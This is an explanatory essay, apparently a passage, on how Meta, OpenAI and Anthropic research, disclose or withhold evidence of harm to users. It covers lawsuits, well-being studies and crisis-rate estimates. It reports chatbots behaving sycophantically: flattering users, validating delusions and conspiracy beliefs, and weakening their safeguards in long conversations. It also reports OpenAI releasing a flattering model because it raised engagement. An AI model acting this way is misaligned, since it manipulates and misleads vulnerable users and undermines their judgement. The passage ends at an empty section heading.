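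The amount in the K.G.M. case is tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar claims could follow it. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that school districts' claims alone could expose technology companies to a theoretical liability of almost $400 billion. Meta settled the first of the school district cases before its trial in June.

Four state attorneys general took Meta to trial in August. On the first day, a former employee testified that the company had downplayed internal research, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. A CBS News video headline describes testimony that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. The parties settled less than ten days after the trial began, so jurors never decided whether that testimony was accurate.

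*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents to check whether the new protections work. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see them. A new foundation will also study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. These arrangements could produce more evidence than Meta's researchers were free to publish, but only if the foundation gets good data.

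### Whether the verdicts teach companies not to look

After the March verdicts, CNBC reported a concern that AI companies would learn from Meta's experience to avoid studying their users. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarizes the argument that companies may become less willing to study harm if courts treat such studies as liabilities. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, said that Meta's research teams had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to.

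There is good evidence for part of this claim. In the four documents from the District of Columbia case, researchers describe lawyers' efforts to block or change studies because of lawsuits. Those efforts came at least two and a half years before the March verdicts, and Meta had already tightened control of research because of the 2021 leak. The verdicts may have added to the pressure on Meta to be cautious, but they did not start it.

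The March penalties were also small compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The company takes in $375 million in about 16 hours. The August settlement equals about a month of revenue, which is enough to affect how a company treats research.

A company that decides not to study its product's effects on users still faces legal risk. Under a negligence rule, it can be liable for a danger it should have known about, and a jury may conclude that a careful company would have checked. Failing to consider and disclose unintended consequences may expose companies to massive liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. Plaintiffs can also prove harm without the company's studies, as New Mexico's investigators did by posing as children.

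Avoiding research on harm may still help a company in court. Ignorance may not prevent a negligence verdict, but it can make punitive damages much harder to win, and those made up half of K.G.M.'s award. What a company should have known also depends partly on what anyone knows. Outside engineers can crash-test a car, but only a chatbot developer has its users' full conversation records. If no developer studies whether users become dependent, each can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That argument will weaken as independent researchers publish more.

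Much of the damage to Meta came from the difference between what it knew and what it told the public. The New Mexico jury punished Meta partly for misleading consumers. The $25 billion penalty in the state's privacy case also followed a finding of deception, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and had nothing to do with research on well-being. Legal experts also expect a court to reduce the penalty on appeal. But it makes up well over half of the $42 billion in recent penalties and settlements counted in Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (2026).

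A company can avoid contradicting its own research by publishing adverse findings, warning users, or making more modest claims about safety. It can also stop doing research and say nothing about well-being. Deception law therefore gives a company a strong reason to be honest about the research it has, but a weaker reason to do more. A company that wants to advertise its product as safe has the most reason to study users, because it needs evidence to support the claim.

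A company that publishes an adverse finding but changes nothing can still be found negligent, because it has shown that it knew about the problem. A report that a company neither acted on nor disclosed hurts it most in court, so the sensible response to the verdicts is to fix the problems that research finds. A company that doubts it would fix them has more reason to avoid the research.

As with the 2014 backlash, outsiders cannot measure the verdicts' effect on research, because they don't know which studies companies considered. The claim that the verdicts deter research is plausible for companies that expect bad findings and don't plan to act on them. It is less convincing for a company that would change its product, because a lawsuit over continuing harm could easily cost more than learning about the harm early.

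### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

AI companies may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so the plaintiffs in Los Angeles had to sue over the design of the apps instead. Olson reports that legal experts say the law does not apply to AI, because a model creates its own content. If they are right, chatbot makers would face ordinary negligence and defective-design claims, in which internal research matters a great deal.

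OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, already face many suits over users' deaths and other harm, as Futurism reported after the March verdicts. Discovery in these cases has so far revealed little to the public, and no suit appears to have made public an internal study of a chatbot's effects on users comparable to the Instagram slides. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the earliest cases, brought by the families of teenagers, before any jury saw the companies' documents.

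During discovery in a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that their experts could look for copied articles. If a court made a similar order in a case about dependence or suicide, the plaintiffs' experts could search the logs for signs of harm. The logs would be incomplete evidence, but they could show a jury what the company would have seen if it had looked, which would make a decision not to look for harm much harder to defend.

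## What AI developers have published about effects on users

Courts have released few documents from chatbot makers, so outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Since March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their own users, including some results that a cautious lawyer might have withheld. The reaction to these studies is the closest available evidence on whether candor harms an AI company.

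### A trial, a survey and three million conversations

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two papers about ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* focuses on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because OpenAI expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. The company selected a group of heavy voice users, made up of anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day, and a group of randomly chosen voice users. In November 2024 it asked both groups 11 questions in a pop-up, and 4,076 people answered. A minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though the heavy users were slightly more likely to. People who ignored the pop-up may have felt differently.

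OpenAI also ran 25 classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. As in Facebook's emotion experiment, an average across all users would hide these few. Over three months, a small number of the heavy users grew more emotional in their conversations and others less so, but OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was responsible.

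OpenAI needed an experiment to find out which effects ChatGPT itself caused. It could have run an A/B test without telling users, but the paper argues that people should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, as many of Facebook's critics had wanted in 2014. OpenAI and MIT instead recruited 2,539 volunteers, of whom 981 finished the 28 days and qualified for a $100 payment. An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers publicly registered their questions before they had the results. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day in text, in a professional voice or in a more expressive voice. Participants talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine combinations of format and topic.

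Fang and colleagues report small differences. People who used either of the chatbot's two voices ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. Discussing personal topics left people lonelier by about the same amount, but less dependent on the chatbot. The advantage of voice shrank as people used it more. People who spent the most time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this was only a correlation.

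Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so its results can show differences between versions of ChatGPT but not whether using it is better or worse than not using it. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, and the most active person averaged 28 minutes. The log analysis suggested that a company should worry most about a small group of very heavy users, but the trial provides almost no evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

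### A flattering update and a reassuring study

In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had released, and then withdrawn, a sycophantic version of ChatGPT. It attributed the problem partly to training, where it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal of which replies were good. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thought that adding the ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases, and said it had learned how many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

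In its account, OpenAI is frank about how it decided to release the flattering version, but it gives no data on users. It did not estimate how many people talked to that version during the few days it was available, or assess whether any of them acted on bad advice. It also did not publish the results of the A/B test that led it to go ahead with the release.

In June 2025, Anthropic published its first large study of emotional conversations, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*. The study started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, as "affective", which included advice on relationships, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted what users said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, mostly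 for safety reasons.

Anthropic also compared the tone of users' first three and last three messages. The tone was slightly more positive at the end, and the company called the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring. The shift is weak evidence of a benefit because, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, people may open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would look like an improvement even if they felt no better.

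The 2.9% is a share of conversations, so the share of users who discuss emotional matters could be much larger. For example, if everyone had the same number of conversations, the figure would be 2.9% when one user in ten devoted 29% of theirs to emotional matters and the rest devoted none.

The study also left out the effects that most worry critics. Anthropic did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions or conspiracy theories, and it excluded extreme patterns of use. It could not study dependence because it did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Anthropic disclosed all of these omissions, but they mean that the study's reassuring findings apply to typical users, who were probably never at much risk.

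### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. The post did not estimate how many people in crisis were using ChatGPT.

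OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare, and that its estimates might change a great deal as its methods improved.

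Most of the announcement was about a better model. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It did not give the earlier rate, so the improvement is hard to judge. After a 65% drop, about 10% of replies would still fall short if the earlier rate was 30%, but only about 1% if it was 3%.

On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's new model met the company's standards 92% of the time and the previous version 27%. This gap exaggerates the difference an ordinary user would notice, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, as it explained in an addendum to the model's safety report. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians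 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

### What 0.07% and 0.15% mean

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Since one person can appear in more than one category, the total for all three is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people a week.

How close these numbers are to the truth depends on the classifier. It can miss people who are in crisis, and it can flag people who aren't. If OpenAI simply counted the people flagged, the true number is:

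People flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real cases that the classifier catches

The table shows how much the answer can move.

| How the classifier performs | Psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Suicidal planning, or emotional attachment (0.15% each) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Misses half of real cases | 1.12 million | 2.4 million |
| Half of its flags are wrong | 280,000 | 600,000 |
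| Misses half, and half of its flags are wrong | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Nine in ten flags are wrong | 56,000 | 120,000 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because when a condition is rare, even a tiny error rate among healthy people produces many false alarms. A classifier that caught every case of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 other people would raise about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users. If it flagged 560,000 people in all, only about 160,000 would be real cases.

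OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. But it did not report in the announcement how often the classifier raised false alarms or missed real cases, or whether it had adjusted its estimates for these errors. The figure of "over a million people" could therefore easily be half or double the true number.

A count of suicidal users would show how many people a flaw in the model could affect. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to one in a thousand of 1.2 million suicidal users each week, that would be 1,200 people a week. Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had made these users better or worse.

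### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined some of the subjects the company's earlier study had avoided. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't their own or act against their own values. For example, a user might send a break-up message exactly as Claude had written it. Anthropic had Claude rate the potential for each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

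In its summary, Anthropic reported severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

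Most of Anthropic's ratings are of what might happen to users. Anthropic found signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a way they regretted in 0.018%. The ratings are also approximate. Anthropic reports that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, so a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". Anthropic's rate for severe false beliefs, 0.076%, can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, because the first is a share of conversations in which Claude behaved badly and the second is a share of users who seemed unwell.

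The most useful finding for other developers is that people gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Users who regretted something they had done rated those conversations poorly, but users who had adopted a false belief kept rating theirs highly. This helps explain what happened to OpenAI in April 2025, because a company that judges its chatbot by what users like will count some of its most harmful conversations as successes.

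Anthropic also chose to report that, in more than 500,000 conversations users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. But it was gradual, and Anthropic could not rule out that different people had started leaving ratings or that users had become more willing to discuss painful subjects.

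### Other work published in 2026

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a different way OpenAI tried to find harm in its logs. It used AI models to pick out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to look for what ChatGPT had done wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in those conversations as in others. Many of the examples are ordinary mistakes, such as code that deleted a user's data, and Sheahan does not say how common any of them are. The method could still help a company notice harms that nobody had thought to test for.

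Anthropic also used its AI to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, Kirchner reports in *Claude Users Reveal Their Hopes and Fears*. According to FLARE, a newsletter, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. They may be well placed to judge the danger, but their fear doesn't show that they were dependent. The sample also would not have included anyone who had already given up Claude because of dependence.

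Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reported an adverse finding and described how the company used it in training. The study examined conversations from about 639,000 people, roughly 6% of whom were asking what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It gave in more often when users argued with it. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on the ways people had argued and used them to train its next models. In a test based on real conversations, one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because the two models differed in many other ways. It also did not know whether Claude had changed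 anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked otherwise.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that give ChatGPT context about earlier signs that a user might be in danger. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Like the October announcement, it did not give the starting rate. It also did not update the estimates of how many users were in crisis, so the public can't tell whether the 0.15% has since risen or fallen.

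In August 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations using their own research questions. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the Oxford group found in preliminary results that users' apparent emotions correlate with Claude's behaviour. Claude may be affecting users' moods, adapting to them, or both.

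### Before and after public pressure

The March 2025 trial looks the most voluntary. OpenAI was collecting data for the survey in autumn 2024, well before the worst publicity about ChatGPT and mental health. There was already some pressure, since a mother had sued Character.AI that year over her son's suicide, but OpenAI was not responding to an accusation about its own product. It also pre-registered the trial, which made an unwelcome result harder to conceal.

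OpenAI's later disclosures in 2025 came after problems with its products. It wrote the May account after withdrawing a product whose faults were visible to millions of people. In August it said that it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to publish sooner. The October estimates followed months of reporting on people who had lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT. Raicu recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the *New York Times* journalist Kashmir Hill had asked in June how widespread the problem was, a question that OpenAI's figures partly answered four months later.

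It is harder to tell whether reputational risk prompted Anthropic's studies. None of them mentions a particular scandal involving Claude, and the first posed less risk to the company because few people use Claude for companionship. The January 2026 study followed a year of stories about chatbots and delusions, which it cites as a reason for the research. Those stories put pressure on the industry rather than on Anthropic in particular, and the company could probably have published nothing without anyone noticing.

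Only the March 2025 trial tested cause and effect, and it tested the effects of voice and topic, not of ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's October estimates and Anthropic's January and April 2026 studies measured how often certain patterns appeared in conversations. This is quicker than running a trial and covers far more people. It may also be safer for the company, which can respond to any count of distressed users by saying they were already distressed, a response it could not give if a trial found harm.

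OpenAI published its October estimates alongside a model that did better, and Anthropic did the same with its April figures on sycophancy. Publishing a problem does less harm to a company's reputation once the company has fixed it, because the finding is then partly good news. The public will therefore hear least about problems that nobody has fixed. The main exception is Anthropic's January study, in which the company reported a problem that seemed to be growing and said that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to solve it.

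### How much developers leave out

Two companies publish a few studies a year, which is not regular reporting. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. That fits what Reuel and colleagues found in developers' own reports.

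The findings OpenAI and Anthropic publish have gaps that make harm harder to judge. OpenAI did not break down its October estimates by age, although teenagers use ChatGPT. Anthropic's studies cover only adults, because it does not allow minors to use Claude. Neither company has followed up months later with the people its classifiers flagged to ask how they were doing, although a company could do this with their consent.

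Outsiders also have to trust the numbers AI companies publish. Researchers in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) say the companies "only release the data they want us to see", and Anka Reuel adds that no independent source can corroborate it. Anthropic's August pilot partly addresses this criticism, since the company gave up most of its control over the outside groups' conclusions. But it kept the raw data, ran the analyses itself and checked every result before release.

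### How the press and critics responded

OpenAI did earn some praise for its candour. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, a column about the March 2025 papers, said OpenAI "deserves real credit" for paying for the research and publishing it. It said Meta, by contrast, had done far less research of this kind since Haugen's leak. The headline was much more alarming than the column, though, and anyone who read only the headline would have taken OpenAI's research as a warning about chatbots.

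Anthropic's June 2025 study got friendlier headlines because its findings were milder. Iyer (2025), in *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, presented it as a correction to the hype. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called it Anthropic's first formal acknowledgment that people use Claude for emotional support. Iyer did not mention in the title or opening that the study had excluded extreme use.

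Coverage of OpenAI's October estimates varied with the number each journalist chose to emphasize. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, multiplied OpenAI's figures to get a total that OpenAI had not stated. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) led with the improvement. Both accounts were accurate, but OpenAI would surely have preferred the second.

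Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, was more sceptical. Raicu quotes his earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that "reflect[s] positively upon the company", and points out that the announcement's subtitle advertised the 65% to 80% improvement. This is a fair criticism, but it is an argument for more disclosure rather than for withholding the figures.

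Coverage of Anthropic's January 2026 study was mixed. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* explained that the worrying patterns were proportionally rare but could still be a large problem in absolute terms. The Decoder devoted a section to users who called Claude their master, and used a quote from one of them as the heading: "Serving master is the meaning of my existence". Severe cases of treating Claude as an authority in this way made up about 1 in 3,900 conversations. RTTNews' *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* cited the study in a story about depression among daily AI users, although Anthropic had measured neither depression nor daily use.

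Companies that published less were also criticized. Platformer's column criticized the companion chatbot companies Character.AI, Replika and Nomi more harshly than it did OpenAI. It had no research from them to discuss, so it quoted their advertising, including Replika's promise of "AI soulmates". No headline about OpenAI's estimates was as damaging as the criticism Meta faced in 2021, when a senator compared the company to the tobacco industry over studies it had refused to hand over.

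This comparison favours candour but is not conclusive. Meta's leaked studies were about teenagers, so Meta would probably have fared worse than OpenAI even if it had published them itself. OpenAI was already under heavy criticism before October, so it is hard to tell how much the estimates added. Headlines are also an imperfect measure of reputation. A company cares more about whether users leave, staff resign or investors worry, which the coverage didn't measure.

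Legal consequences may also take longer to appear than the headlines did. A family suing OpenAI over a suicide can now cite the October estimate as proof of what the company knew, and OpenAI can cite the same announcement to show that it acted. Until a court weighs those arguments, the evidence shows only that publishing uncomfortable figures has brought AI companies some bad headlines and some respect, and that critics have mainly complained that the companies publish too little.

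## What AI developers are reported to have delayed or withheld

Journalists and former employees have described warnings that OpenAI did not act on, problems it did not look for, and a dispute over what it was willing to publish. The fullest account is a *New York Times* article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Fear for OpenAI's reputation could explain some of what they described, but so could commercial pressure, a shortage of staff or honest doubts about a study's method.

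### Early warnings about companion apps

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, other developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One such product was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

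Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the *Times* that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

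Her remark could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case. But she had tested a model, and that test could not show how many people were being harmed. OpenAI did not study its own users' attachment to ChatGPT until autumn 2024, after early testers of its new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you". Nothing in the *Times* account suggests that OpenAI delayed this research because it feared the results. It had dealt with Replika by ending their relationship, and it was unprepared when ChatGPT unexpectedly brought OpenAI millions of customers of its own.

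### Two flattering updates

OpenAI has publicly explained why it released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Employees told the *Times* more about how the company chose that version and what replaced it.

OpenAI engineers built many candidates for an update to GPT-4o, the model that users got by default. They took the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday had decided to withdraw it.

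HH had won on the share of users who returned each day or week, which by April 2025 had become an important measure for the people running ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company tracks it "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, the decision was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. Commercial pressure explains the release of HH better than fear for reputation does, since a company worried mainly about its reputation would have listened to the team that found HH embarrassing.

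OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the update from late March, which became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day. GG was also too flattering, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because it was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

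The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that GG caused any of the crises, and none of the studies OpenAI published in 2025 compared GG's users with users of an earlier version.

OpenAI withdrew HH two days after users began mocking it in public, but it kept GG, whose worst effects happened in private conversations, for months. Reputational risk helped users of HH by pushing the company to fix the fault quickly. It put much less pressure on OpenAI over GG until families and journalists made the harm public.

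### Why nobody was searching for distress

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not know how common they were.

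OpenAI already had some of the tools to search conversations, since it had used classifiers to look for loneliness and affection in its study with MIT. Former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler later examined more than a million words from one user's conversations. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced the user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to him. Brooks's case was extreme, and the same tools might raise many false alarms about ordinary users. Even so, OpenAI could probably have searched a sample of conversations in the spring and had a rough estimate by the summer.

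A likelier explanation than technical difficulty is that OpenAI was looking for harms that governments and the press had already asked about. Reputational risk may have influenced which harms it looked for, because companies have most reason to watch for abuses that have caused scandals before. If so, OpenAI could have missed a new kind of harm even though nobody decided not to look for it.

OpenAI eventually estimated how many of its users were in distress. Its safety team analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August, and the company published the estimates in October. If the sample was as recent as the *Times* account suggests, the estimates describe users of the safer model. They would not indicate how many people showed signs of psychosis or mania in the spring, when GG was the default. OpenAI could run the same analysis on any conversations it still has from those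 months, and the families now suing the company would probably find the result more useful than the published estimates.

### The advice to prompt breaks

The MIT study found that people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. The safety researchers who worked on the study suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were not sure how hard to push the product team for this. Three employees said some of their colleagues doubted the study because of its size and design. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

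The doubts were reasonable because the link between heavy use and worse outcomes was only a correlation, as MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges. The trial also provided little evidence about very long sessions.

But uncertainty about the cause was a good reason to test the prompts. OpenAI could have shown them to a random half of its heaviest users and, a month later, asked both halves how they were doing. If the prompts hadn't helped, OpenAI could easily have removed them.

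OpenAI had also released HH based on an A/B test with a small number of users. Unlike the finding on heavy use, that evidence came from a randomised test, and different people may have made the two decisions. Still, OpenAI went ahead on thin evidence with a change that increased use, but not with one that might have reduced it. The researchers' hesitation suggests that they expected the product team to resist. Those who doubted the method may have been sincere, but commercial pressure probably helped them prevail.

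In October 2025, according to four OpenAI employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were in crisis the same month, so a company can be fairly open about a problem while pressing its staff to increase use.

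OpenAI published the MIT study's finding about heavy users in March 2025, long before acting on it.

### A dispute over research on jobs

The clearest allegation that OpenAI held back findings concerns the economy, not its users' wellbeing. In December 2025, *WIRED*, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

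One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message to colleagues, he reportedly described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment to *WIRED*, so the public knows his message only through other people's accounts.

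OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in a memo to staff that *WIRED* obtained. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was "not just a research institution" and should also "build the solutions" to the problems it raised.

Kwon's position is reasonable when the company can fix what it finds. If OpenAI learns that its chatbot flatters users, it can retrain the chatbot. But it can't do much about a forecast that AI will eliminate a certain kind of job, and a rule that researchers should present a solution with the problem would leave that forecast unpublished. Applied to research on users, the same rule would favour findings that come with a better model, as OpenAI's October estimates did.

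Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist, who manages this research, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and an expert in damage control. The economist's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Publishing a favorable finding does not prove that OpenAI is hiding unfavorable ones, and Gizmodo does not identify any study that the company suppressed. But researchers whose manager reports to the person in charge of the company's public image could easily conclude that unfavorable results will be harder to publish.

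Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, publicly made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, saying that the limits on publishing had "become too much". He said so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he could not publish on everything that mattered to him. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

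If OpenAI did hold back this research, fear for its reputation explains that better than it explains the events of spring 2025. Commercial pressure or a shortage of staff probably would not stop a paper that economists had already written. Doubt about method remains possible, since a reviewer may sincerely think a forecast is weak. Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation, because a worker who lost a job to automation could hardly sue OpenAI for it, whereas Meta's researchers worked under the threat of lawsuits.

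An adverse finding about users also carries that legal threat, so OpenAI seems to have even more reason to withhold one. But different people study effects on users than study effects on jobs. OpenAI's safety teams worked on the MIT study and the October estimates, and both contained results that embarrassed the company. The dispute over jobs makes it more plausible that OpenAI would suppress a finding about users, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

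### Adult content and advertising

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which would lift the ban that dated from the dispute over Replika. OpenAI told the *Times* that it would ask a new council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

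*Inside OpenAI's AI Safety Revolt* (2026), an unsigned article on an obscure website, alleges that the experts unanimously advised against a companion mode for ChatGPT because it might encourage suicide, and that OpenAI continued to develop it. The charge is serious, but the support for it is very weak. If it is true, commercial pressure would be the obvious explanation for why OpenAI overrode advice it had asked for. It would also show a limit of expert councils, because a company that doesn't publish the advice it gets can ignore it with few consequences unless someone leaks it.

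Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in early 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and announced it in a *New York Times* essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." According to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, she warned that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships, and that a business built on this "archive of human candor" would have reasons to influence them in ways nobody yet had the tools to understand. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

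Hitzig's on-the-record criticism was mostly a prediction about what advertising would do to OpenAI's incentives. The published quotations do not accuse the company of hiding a study. In the formula for Finch, F is what the company gains by fixing its product. If Finch earned advertising revenue from every extra minute people spent with its chatbot, a fix that led lonely users to spend less time there would reduce that revenue. F would shrink and could become negative, so Finch would have less reason to run the trial.

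### The staff who read disturbing chats

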